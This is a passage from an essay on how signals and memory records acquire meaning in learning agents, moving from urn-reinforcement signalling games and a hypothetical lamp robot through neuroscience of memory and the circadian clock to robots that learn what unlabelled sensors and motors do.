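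Argiento and colleagues' main theorem is that, with two equally likely states, the proportion of successful trials tends to 1 with probability 1, and the two codes are equally likely to emerge. The hardest part of the proof concerns robots that almost always set the bit to the same value. Such a robot also favours neither code, and because it rarely uses one value of the bit, there is little random variation to push it towards either code. Argiento and colleagues rule out this outcome by comparing the process with Pólya's urn, a model in which each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour, and no colour's share ever settles at zero.

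A short computer program illustrates the rule. One module takes the weather, hot or cold, as input and sends one of two signals, S1 or S2. The other module receives the signal and selects either bundling up or stripping down. In one run, the modules succeeded in 9,941 of 10,000 rounds, almost always by using S1 for hot and S2 for cold. Another run settled on the opposite code, even though S1 had gone with hot in ten early successes. Both runs used the same program and starting weights, so only the random draws determined what S1 came to stand for.

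The theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the two-state game 1,000 times for a million plays each. By the end of a run, the success rate was typically above 99.9%, but three runs were still below 80% and reached a signalling system only later, with further plays.

The theories of Dretske, Millikan and Shea assume a process that keeps a connection because of what the connection achieves. For the lamp robot, the urn rule is that process. The rule does not determine whether a 1 means "the lamp is red" or "turn left", because the same rewards strengthen both halves of the code.

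### Three lamps

With three states, learning can go wrong. Suppose the lamp can also shine blue, the memory has three values and there are three possible turns. Argiento and colleagues noticed in simulations that learning sometimes seemed to stop at an imperfect code, but learning is so slow that they could not be sure it had stopped, and they left the question open.

Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, study games with any number of equally likely states, any number of signals, and one correct act for each state. They prove that the chance of success rises on average from trial to trial and converges, though not necessarily to perfect success. A state may end up with several signals, which are then synonyms, and a signal may end up with several states, which makes it a bottleneck. They also show that learning has a positive probability of ending in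 any arrangement that uses every state and every signal, as long as no link between a state and a signal involves both a synonym and a bottleneck.

This condition explains why the original robot, with two states and two signals, can only end up with one of the two perfect codes. If both values of the bit stood for red, green would have to share one of them, and the link between red and the shared value would violate the condition. With three states and three signals, one state can take two signals while the other two states share the third, which game theorists call partial pooling.

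One of Barrett's runs ended this way after a million plays. To put it in terms of lamps, red led to one memory value 56% of the time and to another 44% of the time, and both values led to the correct turn. Green and blue shared the remaining value, which led to green's turn 62% of the time and to blue's 38%. The chance of success was therefore about

(1 + 0.62 + 0.38) / 3 = 2/3.

Changing the 62% would not help, since any gain after green is an equal loss after blue. Giving blue one of red's two values would fix the problem, but the reader turns red's way on both, so a writer that used either one after a blue lamp would get no reward. Changing the reader's response to either value would not increase its reward either, because those values have only ever followed red.

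Partial pooling becomes more common as the number of states grows. Barrett counted a run as a failure if its success rate was below 0.8 after a million plays. By this measure, 9.6% of runs failed with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021) gives the same rates, rounded. More practice helped little. With four states, 23.2% of runs had failed after 100,000 plays, and 19 out of 100 were still failing after 100 million. Every run still did better than chance. Failed runs with four states tended towards a success rate of about 3/4, compared with 1/4 for guessing.

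Extra signals make failure less likely. In a smaller set of runs with three states, the failure rate fell from 12% with three signals to 1.5% with four, and Barrett saw no failures with five. However, the finished code then contains synonyms, or different signals for the same state. An agent with more internal states than its task needs may therefore learn more reliably, but it may also use several internal states for the same thing.

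### When one state is much more common

The theorem for two lamps assumes that both colours are equally likely. If the lamp is instead red 90% of the time, a robot that always turns left succeeds on 90% of trials without using its memory. Early in training, both of the reader's urns fill with "left" balls, because left is usually correct whatever the bit's value. After a green lamp the robot then almost never earns a reward, so the writer's green urn hardly changes and the bit may never distinguish the colours. Argiento and colleagues report that this can happen in simulations even with two states and two signals.

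Barrett varied the probabilities in the three-state game and ran each version 100 times:

| Probabilities of the three states | Runs that reached a perfect code |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0 |

Even in the last row, the agents succeeded 90% of the time in 63 runs and 80% of the time in the other 37. They would also succeed 80% of the time by always choosing the act for the common state. As Skyrms observes of the two-state game, a greater disparity between the states' probabilities makes signalling more likely to fail but reduces the loss when it does. However, rare states can matter more than common ones. Predators are rare, for example, but an animal that ignores them loses a great deal. If a correct turn after green earned nine times as much as one after red, always turning left and always turning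 right would each earn 0.9 on average, so an agent that ignored the lamp would no longer do better by favouring one side.

In 1996 Skyrms wrote that "the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty". He later withdrew this claim because selection, like learning, can fail to produce perfect signaling. In simulations of the three-state game under the replicator dynamics, 4.7% of trials ended in partial pooling. Adding a little mutation seems to eliminate partial pooling. It also eliminates total pooling in the two-state game, as long as the more common state has a probability below about 0.78.

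Changes to the learning rule can help in a similar way. With four states, Barrett found that adding one ball for a success and removing one for a failure raised the share of successful runs from 78.1% to 99.2%, but removing two lowered it to 76%. With eight states, even removing one ball per failure was worse than no punishment. Forgetting worked more consistently. When Barrett multiplied the weights by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 after each play, all 100 runs with three, four or eight states approached perfect success.

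Shearer proves, in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, that a different reinforcement rule, built from a sequence of yes-or-no decisions, always reaches an optimal code. This holds for any number of states with any probabilities, provided there are as many signals as states. Imperfect codes are therefore a weakness of the urn rule, not of learning from reward in general. Without knowing an agent's learning rule, we can't assume that its internal states will make every useful distinction they could.

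### Signals made of parts

Unlike Harnad's symbols, a single memory bit does not combine with anything. Suppose the lamp varies in brightness as well as colour, and the robot has four possible turns and two memory bits, each set by a separate writer. Barrett simulated a game of this kind, in which two senders each have two signals and cannot see what the other sends. In about three quarters of runs, each pair of signals came to identify one of the four states. The agents appear to have invented a simple grammar.

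In *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, Freeborn (2025) uses a test devised by Travis LaCroix to argue that the receiver in such a game does not understand the parts of a message. One sender reports whether a professor is wearing a dress or a suit, and the other reports whether it is red or blue. After the receiver has learned all four combinations, the second sender replaces "red" with a new word, "rouge". A receiver that understood the parts would still learn from "dress, rouge" that the professor is wearing a dress. The standard receiver learns nothing, because it has a separate urn for each pair of words it has already seen and none for this new pair.

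A complete message carries 2 bits of information, and half of all messages contain the replaced word. The average loss is 1 bit if those messages now carry no information, but would be only half a bit if they still carried 1 bit about the garment. In Freeborn's simulation, the standard receiver loses almost 1 bit on average.

Freeborn's simplest remedy gives the receiver an urn for each word. The "red" urn fills up equally with balls for the red dress and the red suit, and the "dress" urn with balls for the red dress and the blue dress. If the receiver pools the two urns and draws a ball at random, it picks the red dress only half the time. Freeborn therefore has it choose by a softmax, a function that exaggerates differences, so it nearly always picks the act that both words support. The agents then learn the full code, and replacing a word loses about half a bit of information. Freeborn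 notes that this receiver is effectively a very simple neural network. A more elaborate receiver, which keeps counts for single words and for pairs, also solves the problem.

Whether an agent's states have meaningful parts thus depends on how the receiver that reads them learns. The two senders behave the same way in both versions, so an observer who looked only at how the signals vary with the state of the world could not tell which kind of receiver was using them.

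### Does the model assume what it should explain?

All these models start with a sender, a receiver and a set of signals that have no other use. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, object that such models cannot explain how communication begins, only how an existing system changes into a better one. The same objection applies to the lamp robot, because an engineer decided that one process would set the memory bit, that another would read it, and that the bit would do nothing else.

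The objection is weaker for signals inside a robot than for signals between animals, because a wire can connect two components without determining what a 1 will stand for. But the objection is correct that the urn rule explains only how an existing channel acquires a code. Explaining how something becomes a channel requires a different model.

Blythe and Scott-Phillips simulated agents that live on a grid with food at random places. Each agent can move and has a light. Four inherited numbers determine how much it moves, whether it heads for lights, how much it uses its own light, and whether it does so where there is food. When all four numbers started at zero, communication did not evolve in any of 500 runs of 1,000 generations, although the agents would have benefited from it. Communication could evolve when the agents already lit up at food or moved towards lights.

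An existing habit of lighting up led to communication more often than an existing habit of following lights. Blythe and Scott-Phillips suspected that this was because moving about helps an agent find food even when nobody is signalling, whereas a light is useless until others respond to it. When they adjusted the scores to remove this advantage, the results from the two starting points were much more similar. The agents on the grid started out neither signalling nor responding to signals. The untrained lamp robot avoids this problem because its bit already varies and its turns can already depend on the bit, so some trials earn a reward by luck.

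In *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, Quinn evolved neural networks to control pairs of simulated robots, and signals evolved from the robots' ordinary movement. Each pair had to travel 25 cm together without colliding or moving out of sensor range. Each robot had only two wheels and a ring of proximity sensors, which had a range of about 5 cm and could not detect which way the other robot was facing. One robot had to lead and the other had to follow, but neither was assigned a role. Of 30 evolutionary runs, 27 succeeded.

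In the run that Quinn describes in detail, both robots begin by rotating. The first to face its partner moves in close and rocks back and forth. If the second robot senses something very close while it is still rotating, it backs away and becomes the leader, and the first robot follows. The early robots had no such response and drove straight ahead. Later ones evolved ways of avoiding collisions, which left some pairs stuck face to face. Some robots then began to reverse when another stayed close for long enough, which freed them. After that, moving in close became a way to get the partner to reverse.

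The evidence for this route is still limited. *The origins of communication revisited* describes an attempt to test Quinn's finding with a similar task and a completely different kind of agent. Similar behaviour emerged, but it was unclear whether it was communication, and adding sensory noise and internal state gave inconclusive results. Quinn's robots evolved over generations, so Quinn's experiment does not show that a single agent could make the same transition by learning.

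### Games that assemble themselves

*Self-Assembling Games* (Barrett and Skyrms, 2015) connects such histories to the urn models. Its definition of an agent covers anything that can make its actions depend on those of another system, including a functional unit inside a single animal. In a cue-reading game, the sender's behaviour is fixed and only the receiver learns. In a sensory-manipulation game, only the sender learns. Male frogs of some species, for example, seem to have evolved calls that exploit preferences the females already had. Either game can become Lewis's game if the fixed side also begins to adapt.

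These simpler games are also easier to learn. Suppose that a quirk of the lamp robot's circuitry always leaves the bit at 1 after red and at 0 after green, before any training. The bit is then a cue, and only the reader has to learn. After one rewarded left turn, the chance of success is

1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12,

or about 0.583, compared with 0.514 when both sides have to learn. If rewards then begin to shape how the circuit sets the bit, the cue becomes a signal. Nobody has to introduce a new channel for this to happen.

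The full lamp robot is harder to train than the two-part version because the plan bit adds a third link to the chain. If all three links learn by the urn rule, the first reward raises the chance of success from 1/2 to only 217/432, or about 0.502. This improvement is a sixth of what it was without the plan bit, because near-random choices in the other links dilute a slight bias in any one link. Barrett and Skyrms report that a chain of three takes a very long time to learn from scratch but can form quickly from parts that already work. If two of the robot's three links were already reliable, the first reward would raise the chance of success to 7/12, as in the cue-reading game.

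An agent can also reuse a whole code. Barrett and Skyrms describe experiments in which jays learned a ranking of seven colours from neighbouring pairs alone. When shown pairs that were not neighbours, pinyon jays still chose the higher colour 86% of the time and scrub jays 77%. To model this, they first trained agents to rank one set of stimuli, then gave them a new set and let them learn only how to match the new stimuli to the old ones. Agents typically needed 10 million plays to reach a success rate above 75% on the first set, and 100,000 plays to pass 80% on the second. The two stages used different learning rules, so not all of the reduction comes from reuse, but the second task is plainly simpler. If a buzzer replaced the lamp, the lamp robot could likewise keep everything from the memory bit onwards and learn only which pitch to treat as red.

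Barrett and Skyrms admit that they still stipulate what each agent responds to. In Barrett's *Self-Assembling Games and the Evolution of Salience* (2020), reinforcement determines this too. The agents learn to attend to whichever sources of information lead to successful action, while also learning how to use them. A reader with access to several of the robot's components could learn this way to depend on the memory bit and ignore the rest. It could learn to use the warmth of the casing only if some part of the robot could already detect heat, however much that warmth revealed about the lamp.

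## Records of past observations as messages to a later self

The writer and the reader in a signalling model are usually two animals or two parts of one agent, but they can also be one agent at two different times. Godfrey-Smith (2013), in *Genetic, Epigenetic, and Neural Memory Systems*, proposes that memory is signalling of this kind. The agent observes something that will matter later but cannot yet act on it, so it leaves a mark to consult when it can act but can no longer make the observation. Godfrey-Smith concedes that this idea is only a vague metaphor without a theory of communication, and he takes that theory from Lewis and Skyrms.

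The lamp robot's memory bit is a signal only if the rule that sets it and the rule that acts on it each exist partly because of the other. The robot sets the bit to 1 after a red lamp because a 1 has led it to turn left, and it turns left on a 1 because a 1 has followed red lamps.

The robot needs this message only because the lamp is dark when the turn is due. If the lamp stayed lit, or if the robot could turn as soon as the lamp came on, it could earn every reward without the message.

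*The act of remembering* (2020) formally describes agents that, like the cart built by Peshkin and colleagues, can write to a memory as one of their actions. Adding such a memory cannot lower the best reward available, since the agent can ignore it. If the memory can hold enough, an agent that responds only to its present observation and its memory can do as well as one that uses its whole history.

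Signalling between animals often breaks down because their interests conflict. The lamp robot's two stages share one reward, so their interests don't conflict. The interests of a person's stages sometimes do, as Planer and Godfrey-Smith note, which is why people find ways to bind themselves in advance to a decision they expect to regret.

### How a reward reaches an earlier act of writing

The reward arrives after the turn, long after the robot has set its memory bit. The urn rule handles this delay by keeping the writer's ball out of its urn until the end of the trial. The missing ball is itself a kind of memory, since even in an untrained robot you could tell the lamp's colour by checking which of the writer's urns was a ball short. The reader cannot use this information, because it affects only the step that returns the balls. The robot must already be able to keep this trace of its own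 actions before it can learn to record its observations.

Engineers call this an eligibility trace. Peshkin and colleagues compared two learning rules on their cart with a memory bit. The first, SARSA(1), waits until the end of a trial and adjusts its estimate of each choice towards the reward that followed. The second, VAPS(1), gives each choice a trace proportional to

(times the agent made the choice) − (times its policy would lead us to expect).

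Suppose the lamp robot sets its bit to 1 after 90% of red lamps. If it sets the bit to 1 again and earns a reward, the trace for that choice is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If it sets the bit to 0 instead and still earns a reward, the trace is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the unusual choice gets nine times as much credit. Peshkin and colleagues designed one task to show how SARSA and VAPS differ. It has a second loading place, and loading there ruins the rest of the trial. They expected SARSA to penalise every choice along the way and VAPS to penalise only the choice to load there.

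Brains may bridge delays in a similar way. According to *Solving the Credit Assignment Problem With the Prefrontal Cortex*, recent activity can leave the connections between neurons open to change for several seconds, for example through raised calcium levels in the receiving cell. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* includes such a trace in a model of two brain areas, the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia. The model has to learn where to store each item and where to read from later. When it recalls an item, a burst or dip of dopamine indicates whether the reward was better or worse than expected. Because the trace marks the model's recent decisions, one dopamine signal can adjust both how it stores items and how it reads them.

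If later use shapes what an agent writes, a different task should change what it writes. *How Attention Can Create Synaptic Tags for the Learning of Working Memories* describes evidence of this from monkeys. When monkeys learn to remember where a stimulus appeared, neurons in one part of the parietal cortex keep firing in a way that depends on its location. When they learn to sort stimuli into categories, the sustained firing depends on the boundary between the categories. The finding fits Godfrey-Smith's proposal but does not identify the learning mechanism.

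Assigning credit is harder when an agent writes many records and later uses only a few. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, trained a language model to write notes on long conversations, which a second model then used to answer questions. A single reward for the final answer would credit irrelevant notes and penalise good notes written alongside a bad one. So they also tested the notes from each stretch of about ten turns separately, and traced the facts in later answers back to the stretches they came from. They also penalised storing too much, because rewarding recall alone would encourage the model to store everything. The trained model averaged 55.49% across four memory systems, compared with 54.62% for Claude Opus 5.

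Fei and colleagues kept the second model, which reads the notes, fixed during training. If both models had been learning, better answers might have come from better reading rather than better notes. With the reader fixed, only the notes adapt. This can work because the reader already understands English. The lamp robot starts without a competent reader, so its two rules have to develop together.

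### Records and cues

Peshkin and colleagues give the everyday example of putting a book by the door so that you remember to take it to work. Muddy boots by the door may remind you that it rained yesterday, but you did not leave them there as a reminder. The boots are only a cue, because the consequences of using them have no effect on how they got there. The book is more like the lamp robot's memory bit, because you put it there to affect what you do when you see it.

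One way to distinguish a record of this kind from a cue is to change how the agent responds to it. Suppose an engineer rewires a trained lamp robot so that a 1 always leads to a right turn, and then continues the training. If rewards shape how the robot sets its bit, it will gradually start setting the bit the opposite way. If the bit follows the lamp only because of a quirk in the circuitry, the bit will follow the lamp as before, and the robot will keep turning the wrong way. Robots of these two kinds might have behaved identically before the rewiring.

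Feedback can also make a record more elaborate in small steps, but nothing improves a cue this way. DNA looks like an exception. It is very complex and the cell has machinery that reads it, but Godfrey-Smith argues that it has no writer. Mutations happen, and the organisms that carry them either survive and reproduce or fail to. He calls the result an evolve-read system. Selection has made the genome useful to read, but no process inside the organism wrote it in response to an observation.

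### Memory that is read and memory that only acts

A lamp robot controlled by a neural network would have two kinds of memory. Its memory bit lasts for one trial, and a separate process reads it. Its connection strengths last much longer and change how the robot behaves, but no process reads them to determine what happened on earlier trials. Scientists disagree about which is the better model for memory in the brain.

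On the usual view, which *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* traces to the psychologist Donald Hebb, a memory consists of a pattern of strengths in the synapses, the connections between neurons. Gallistel and King (2009), in *Memory and the Computational Brain*, argue that neuroscience also needs an addressable read/write memory, one that can put a value in a particular place and fetch it later, as a computer's does. John Donahoe defended the usual view in a review of their book, saying that the brain contains a "write-only" memory. Gallistel replied that it would be pointless for the brain to write something it could not read. Godfrey-Smith suggests that "write-activate" would better express Donahoe's view, which is that experience leaves traces in the brain that usefully affect later behaviour without anything reading them.

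Gallistel (2021) bases much of his case in *The physical basis of memory* on desert ants. A foraging ant may wander for more than an hour and cover over a kilometre, then head straight home. It navigates by dead reckoning, adding up the direction and length of every step to keep a running estimate of its position. When it finds food, it stores a copy of that estimate as the food's location, and it reverses the estimate to get the direction and distance of its nest. Gallistel thinks a mechanism for conducting activity from one neuron to another is unsuited to this, because the ant needs a stored quantity that it can add to, copy and use in calculations that nobody could have predicted when the ant stored it.

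He calculates that an ant taking a million steps of a millimetre each must generate about two million distinguishable values in under an hour, a million for each of two coordinates. But the ant needs only its latest position to get home, and 20 bits are enough to distinguish a million values. For the orthodox view, the amount of storage is therefore less of a difficulty than keeping the total from leaking away over an hour and making it available to different calculations.

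Gallistel concludes that the brain probably stores such quantities in molecules inside neurons, perhaps in something like RNA. In *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory*, Trettenbrein also doubts that synapses store memories, and cites experiments on neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*. Researchers used drugs to eliminate the synapses that learning had produced, and the memory could still be restored. Langille and Brown (2018), in *The Synaptic Theory of Memory*, reply that activity at synapses is the first step in a chain of biochemical events, and that the networks that hold memories still depend on changes to synapses to form.

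Where the brain stores a memory is a separate question from whether anything reads it. Planer and Godfrey-Smith imagine an animal that hides two items of food and uses the strengths of two synapses to represent how long ago it hid each one. A process that compared the two strengths to find the more recently hidden item would be reading synapses. Conversely, a molecule could change how a neuron fires without anything reading it. The ant is good evidence that some brains contain quantities that later processes use as quantities, but weaker evidence that those quantities have addresses, as they do in a computer. *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010) objects that most cognitive neuroscientists already accept that the brain has representations, and that the mechanisms they propose are not clearly too weak for the abilities Gallistel and King describe.

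Many artificial agents remember through the hidden state of a recurrent network, a set of unit activities that the network updates at every step. A single unit is enough for the lamp task:

h(t) = tanh(w × h(t − 1) + u × x(t)).

Here h is the unit's activity, w and u are connection weights, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The input x is 1 for red, −1 for green and 0 in the dark, and the robot turns left if h is positive. With w = 2 and u = 3, a red lamp raises h from 0 to 0.995, and in the dark h settles near 0.96. With w = 0.5, h falls to 0.46, 0.23 and 0.11 over the next three steps, so even a little noise would soon obscure the record. The network must therefore learn to preserve the record as well as to write it.

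This hidden state looks more like the orthodox picture of the brain than like Gallistel and King's. It has no address, and the activity that holds the past also helps compute what happens next. The neuroscientist Christof Koch similarly described the brain's memory as "everywhere, intermixed with computational elements". But the hidden state is not a clear case of Donahoe's kind of memory either. Training adjusts the weights that set h together with the weights that turn h into an action, so writing and reading shape each other even though the network has no separate parts for them. Godfrey-Smith's account allows for partial cases like this. The network's connection weights, which training changes but no part of the network reads, are closer to write-activate memory.

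Engineers have also built networks with a memory closer to the one Gallistel and King have in mind. *Memory Augmented Control Networks* (2017) describes the differentiable neural computer, in which a recurrent network learns to write to and read from a separate table of numbers. At each step it can use every location in the table, each to a different degree. Since networks can learn to use either kind of memory, we cannot infer which kind an animal has from the fact that it learns.

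### The clock that does not tell the time

Viera (2025), in *Representation Without Informative Signalling*, argues that a brain can represent something without sending any signal about it. His example is the suprachiasmatic nucleus (SCN), the main part of the daily clock in mammals. Animals with a damaged SCN lose most of their daily rhythms. In one study of chipmunks released into the wild, those with a damaged SCN were active at night, and weasels killed many more of them than of those with an intact SCN.

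Viera's argument depends on a distinction between possessing information and transmitting it. Some tumours turn the surrounding brain tissue blue. The colour carries information about the tumour but does not affect other parts of the brain. The firing of the same tissue may carry information about objects the animal sees, and this firing does affect other regions. A state transmits information only if it influences a receiver through the property that carries the information. By this standard, the lamp robot's warm casing possesses information about the lamp but does not transmit it to anything that controls the turn.

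Viera claims that the SCN has information about the time of day but does not transmit it. Each of its output regions releases a fixed mixture of chemicals when it becomes active, and the target responds in a fixed way, for example by starting to produce melatonin. When the seasons change or food appears at a different hour, the SCN changes when it releases the mixture but not what the mixture contains. The same output can therefore occur at different times of day.

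Suppose a particular output of the clock can come at any of four equally likely hours, depending on the season. Someone who knew the state of the whole clock could identify the hour out of 24, which takes log₂ 24 = 4.58 bits. Someone who detected only the output would still have 2 bits of uncertainty, so the output would give them 2.58 bits. Viera accepts that outputs may carry ambiguous information like this, but he denies that it explains why the animal does well, because the animal benefits from acting at the right hour, not just at any of the four.

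Viera compares two parents whose children cannot keep track of time. The first announces the time, and the children work out what to do. The second just calls out "school!" or "soccer!" at the right moments. The second parent never tells the children the time but has to know it. Viera thinks the SCN works like the second parent.

A defender of the signalling account could reply that the clock sends signals about coming events, not about the time. In another study that Viera cites, rats learned to expect heat at a particular time of day and lowered their body temperature in advance. The clock's output to the system that controls temperature might then mean that heat is coming. This fits Millikan's approach to content, which *Teleosemantics* (2016) also uses, because lowering body temperature is appropriate when heat is coming, whatever the time of day.

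Viera agrees that the outputs may have contents tied to particular actions, but he argues that the clock as a whole does not. Information about weasels cannot explain why an animal regulates its temperature successfully. If the weasels died out, the clock would remain just as useful for everything else. When something shifts the whole clock, the different behaviours shift together. The clock is useful for all these behaviours because it keeps track of time. I find this persuasive about the clock's overall state, because an animal can attach a new event, such as a change in feeding time, to a rhythm it already has.

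Timing also matters to what an output could mean. Planer and Godfrey-Smith discuss Millikan's point that an alarm call means something like "danger here now", so the moment of the call is part of its content. The receiver needs no special rule to interpret the timing, because it responds when the call comes. An output of the SCN could likewise mean "the conditions for sleep hold now". In reply to a similar suggestion, Viera says that being produced at a particular hour makes no difference to an output's effect on its target. That is true of the hour, but when the target responds still depends on when the output arrives. The output can therefore mean "now" without meaning "nine o'clock", which leaves Viera's main claim intact.

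Godfrey-Smith's idea of signalling over time suggests a different reply. Light is the main influence that sets the clock, so the clock's state in the evening depends partly on light that reached the eyes many hours earlier. One could describe that state as a message from the morning to the evening. Viera rejects several ways of finding signals inside the SCN, partly because the output regions are part of the clock and so are not separate receivers that lack its information. This objection is weaker when the sender and receiver are earlier and later stages of the clock, because the evening stage does not receive the morning's light. But the clock has no distinct steps of writing and reading, so it is at best a partial case of signalling over time, like the hidden state of a recurrent network.

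Viera concludes that representation is basically a matter of control, and that control requires informative signals only when the receiver has several actions to choose from. A target that can only start producing melatonin needs only a well-timed trigger. The lamp robot has to choose between two turns at a fixed point in each trial, so if the trigger were the same after both colours, the robot could do no better than chance.

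## Learning what unlabelled sensors and motors do

The lamp robot can learn to choose between its two turns only because an engineer wired its light sensor to the process that sets the memory bit, and its plan bit to the wheels. If the robot instead had dozens of input lines and several output lines, and nothing indicated which of them led to light sensors or wheels, it could still try the outputs and see how the inputs change.

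### Twenty-nine inputs and two outputs

In *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, Pierce and Kuipers (1997) gave this problem to a program that controlled a simulated robot in a room six metres by four. At each time step, the program received 29 numbers and sent out two. It started with no information about what they did, except that nothing changed when both outputs were zero. The first 24 inputs came from a ring of distance sensors, one of which was broken and always read 0.2. The next was the battery's voltage, and the last four made up a compass. The two outputs drove a pair of treads like a tank's.

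The program begins by sending random commands for a second each and comparing the inputs in pairs. One measure of how much two inputs differ is the average gap between their values at the same moment:

d₁(i, j) = average over time of |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

A second measure, d₂, compares how often the two inputs fall within each range of values, regardless of when. The program counts two inputs as similar if, on both measures, the difference between them is less than twice the difference between each one and the input most similar to it. Adjacent distance sensors usually pass this test because they tend to face the same wall. Sensors on opposite sides of the ring may not, so the program also groups inputs that are connected by a chain of similar ones. After five simulated minutes, it had put the 23 working distance sensors in one group and left each of the other six inputs on its own.

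To work out how the sensors were arranged, the program treated d₁ as a physical distance and looked for positions that would produce those distances. An exact solution for 23 sensors could need 22 dimensions, but two of them accounted for most of the variation. In those two dimensions, the sensors formed a ring in the right order, with a gap where the broken one should have been. The same procedure recovered a five-by-five grid from a simulated camera with 25 light sensors.

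Once the sensors have positions, the program can measure how patterns move across them. At each sensor, it multiplies the change in the reading over time by the difference between that reading and its neighbours'. It averages the results over many trials of each command, then uses principal component analysis to find a few independent patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. Turning on the spot produces the strongest pattern, and driving straight produces the second. A third was nearly as strong as the second, but no command produced it, so the program ignored it. The best command for turning was (−0.66, 0.74), which runs the treads at similar speeds in opposite directions, and the best for driving straight was (0.74, 0.68), which runs them at similar speeds in the same direction. The program could then replace its two tread controls with one control for turning and one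 for advancing.

The program next looked for quantities that these controls change in a predictable way. The most useful was a local minimum among the readings around the ring, which is the distance to a nearby wall. Turning leaves this minimum unchanged. Advancing lowers it when the robot faces the wall, raises it when the robot faces away, and has almost no effect when the robot is parallel to the wall. The program used these regularities to learn to approach a wall and drive along it, with small turns to correct its course. In a T-shaped room, it could reuse what it had learned about the sensors and motors, and had to relearn only the driving behaviours. It could then use those behaviours in an empty room without further training.

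The method does not depend on the inputs measuring distance. If all the working sensors reported closeness instead (1 minus the present reading), the differences among them would be the same, and so would the ring. The flow would also be the same, because both numbers multiplied at each sensor would change sign. The distance to the wall would then be a local maximum, but the program tests maxima as well as minima. As with the lamp robot's two codes, either convention works if the rest of the system fits it. The program learns how its lines relate to one another and to its commands, which is enough to follow a wall.

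However, the program can mistake a feature of the room for a feature of the robot's body. In a room only half a metre wide, opposite sensors often gave similar readings because both faced a nearby wall. The best layout for the sensors then had four dimensions, and the program identified three basic movements, although the robot has only two. In a circular room, the program identified turning and advancing correctly but found no quantity it could control. A robot driving beside a curved wall does not stay at the same distance from it for long, so the program could not predict the effect of advancing.

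The program's designers also built in a good deal of statistics and control theory, and chose the kinds of quantity it could test. In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues (2001) described the 1997 work as solving a very restricted version of the problem.

### Moving without changing the code

Pierce and Kuipers's program receives raw readings, but most neurons receive only signals that other neurons have already processed. An experimenter can find out what a neuron's firing S indicates about a stimulus I by using Bayes' theorem:

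P(I | S) = P(S | I) × P(I) / P(S).

An experimenter can estimate P(S | I) by presenting various stimuli and recording the firing. In *Autonomous Acquisition of the Meaning of Sensory States Through Sensory-Invariance Driven Action*, Choe and Bhamidipati point out that the next neuron in the chain cannot do this because it has no separate access to the stimulus. They suggest that an agent can use its own movements instead.

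The simulated agent looks at an image through a small window. Several filters each respond to lines at a particular angle, and the agent receives only a code for the matching filter. It can shift its gaze in several directions. When the window is over a long diagonal line, moving along the line keeps the same filter active, while moving across it usually changes the code. An agent that learns which movements leave each code unchanged will therefore trace the lines it encounters, even though it has no description of a line or an angle.

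In the first version, the agent kept a table with a score for each combination of four codes and eight directions. A move that kept the code the same raised the score, and a move that changed the code lowered it, by 0.01 times the length of the current run of successes or failures. After up to 500 steps on each image, each code had its highest scores for the two directions along the line.

Choe, Yang and Eng (2007), in *Autonomous Learning of the Semantics of Internal Sensory States*, used a more graded reward. Let r(t) be the list of all the filters' responses at time t, scaled to have length 1. The reward for a move is the dot product

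ρ = r(t) · r(t + 1),

which is 1 if the responses stay the same and −1 if they reverse. The agent adds 0.002 × ρ to the score for that code and direction, then rescales the code's scores so that they add up to 1. For example, if all eight directions start at 0.125, a move that leaves the responses unchanged raises its own score to 0.127 / 1.002, or about 0.1267, and lowers each of the others to about 0.1248. The agent has to move on every step, because otherwise it could earn the full reward by staying still. The steps also have to be large enough, since after a very small step the view would be almost the same in any direction.

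After 200,000 steps on an artificial image of crossing lines, the highest scores again matched the angles of the lines. The agent did nearly as well on four photographs, with eight filters and sixteen directions, but it made some errors and its gaze tended to drift off curved edges. A motorised webcam pointed at a house plant learned a similar table. In *Motion-Based Autonomous Grounding*, Choe and Smith (2006) got comparable results on a photograph with up to 32 filters. They replaced the first version's rule, which they called ad hoc, with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning.

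The agent does not need to know what its movements are either. If an engineer shuffled the motor commands, so that the one for "up" moved the gaze left, the agent would learn a shuffled table and still trace lines. One could object that the agent has only linked one set of unlabelled signals to another. Choe and colleagues reply that the most basic kind of understanding is acting in a way that suits the thing understood, which does not require knowledge about the action. Millikan's account partly supports this reply. The agent learned to respond to the diagonal code with a diagonal movement because there was usually a diagonal line to follow, so the code is wrong when noise produces it where there is no such line.

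Choe (2011), in *Action-Based Autonomous Grounding*, makes the stronger claim that a passive agent cannot solve the grounding problem. Pierce and Kuipers's results suggest that this goes too far, at least for the layout of sensors. Their robot moved while it collected data, but the program worked out that the sensors formed a ring from their readings, without using the motor commands. Choe and colleagues respond to a similar objection by saying that such methods need a rich array of raw readings, which later stages of processing don't receive.

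They also accept that their method does not suit smell or colour, because no pattern of movement corresponds to a particular shade in the way that a diagonal movement corresponds to a diagonal line. The lamp robot could not use the method to find out what its memory bit stands for, because only the reward can connect a left turn with red.

### Predictions that an agent can check

Some reinforcement learning researchers try to build all of an agent's knowledge from predictions about its own inputs. This approach, called predictive knowledge, describes the world only in terms of sensation, behaviour and time (Kearney and Oxton, 2019, *Making Meaning*). The agent can test what it has learned by continuing to act, and nobody has to give it categories such as "wall".

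The basic unit is the general value function. An ordinary value function estimates how much reward an agent will receive from now on, whereas a general one can estimate the future total of any signal. Its definition has three parts: a policy π, which specifies how the agent will behave; the signal to add up, called the cumulant C; and a discount γ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later values and can drop to 0 to end the sum. The total from time t onwards is

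G(t) = C(t+1) + γ(t+1) C(t+2) + γ(t+1) γ(t+2) C(t+3) + …

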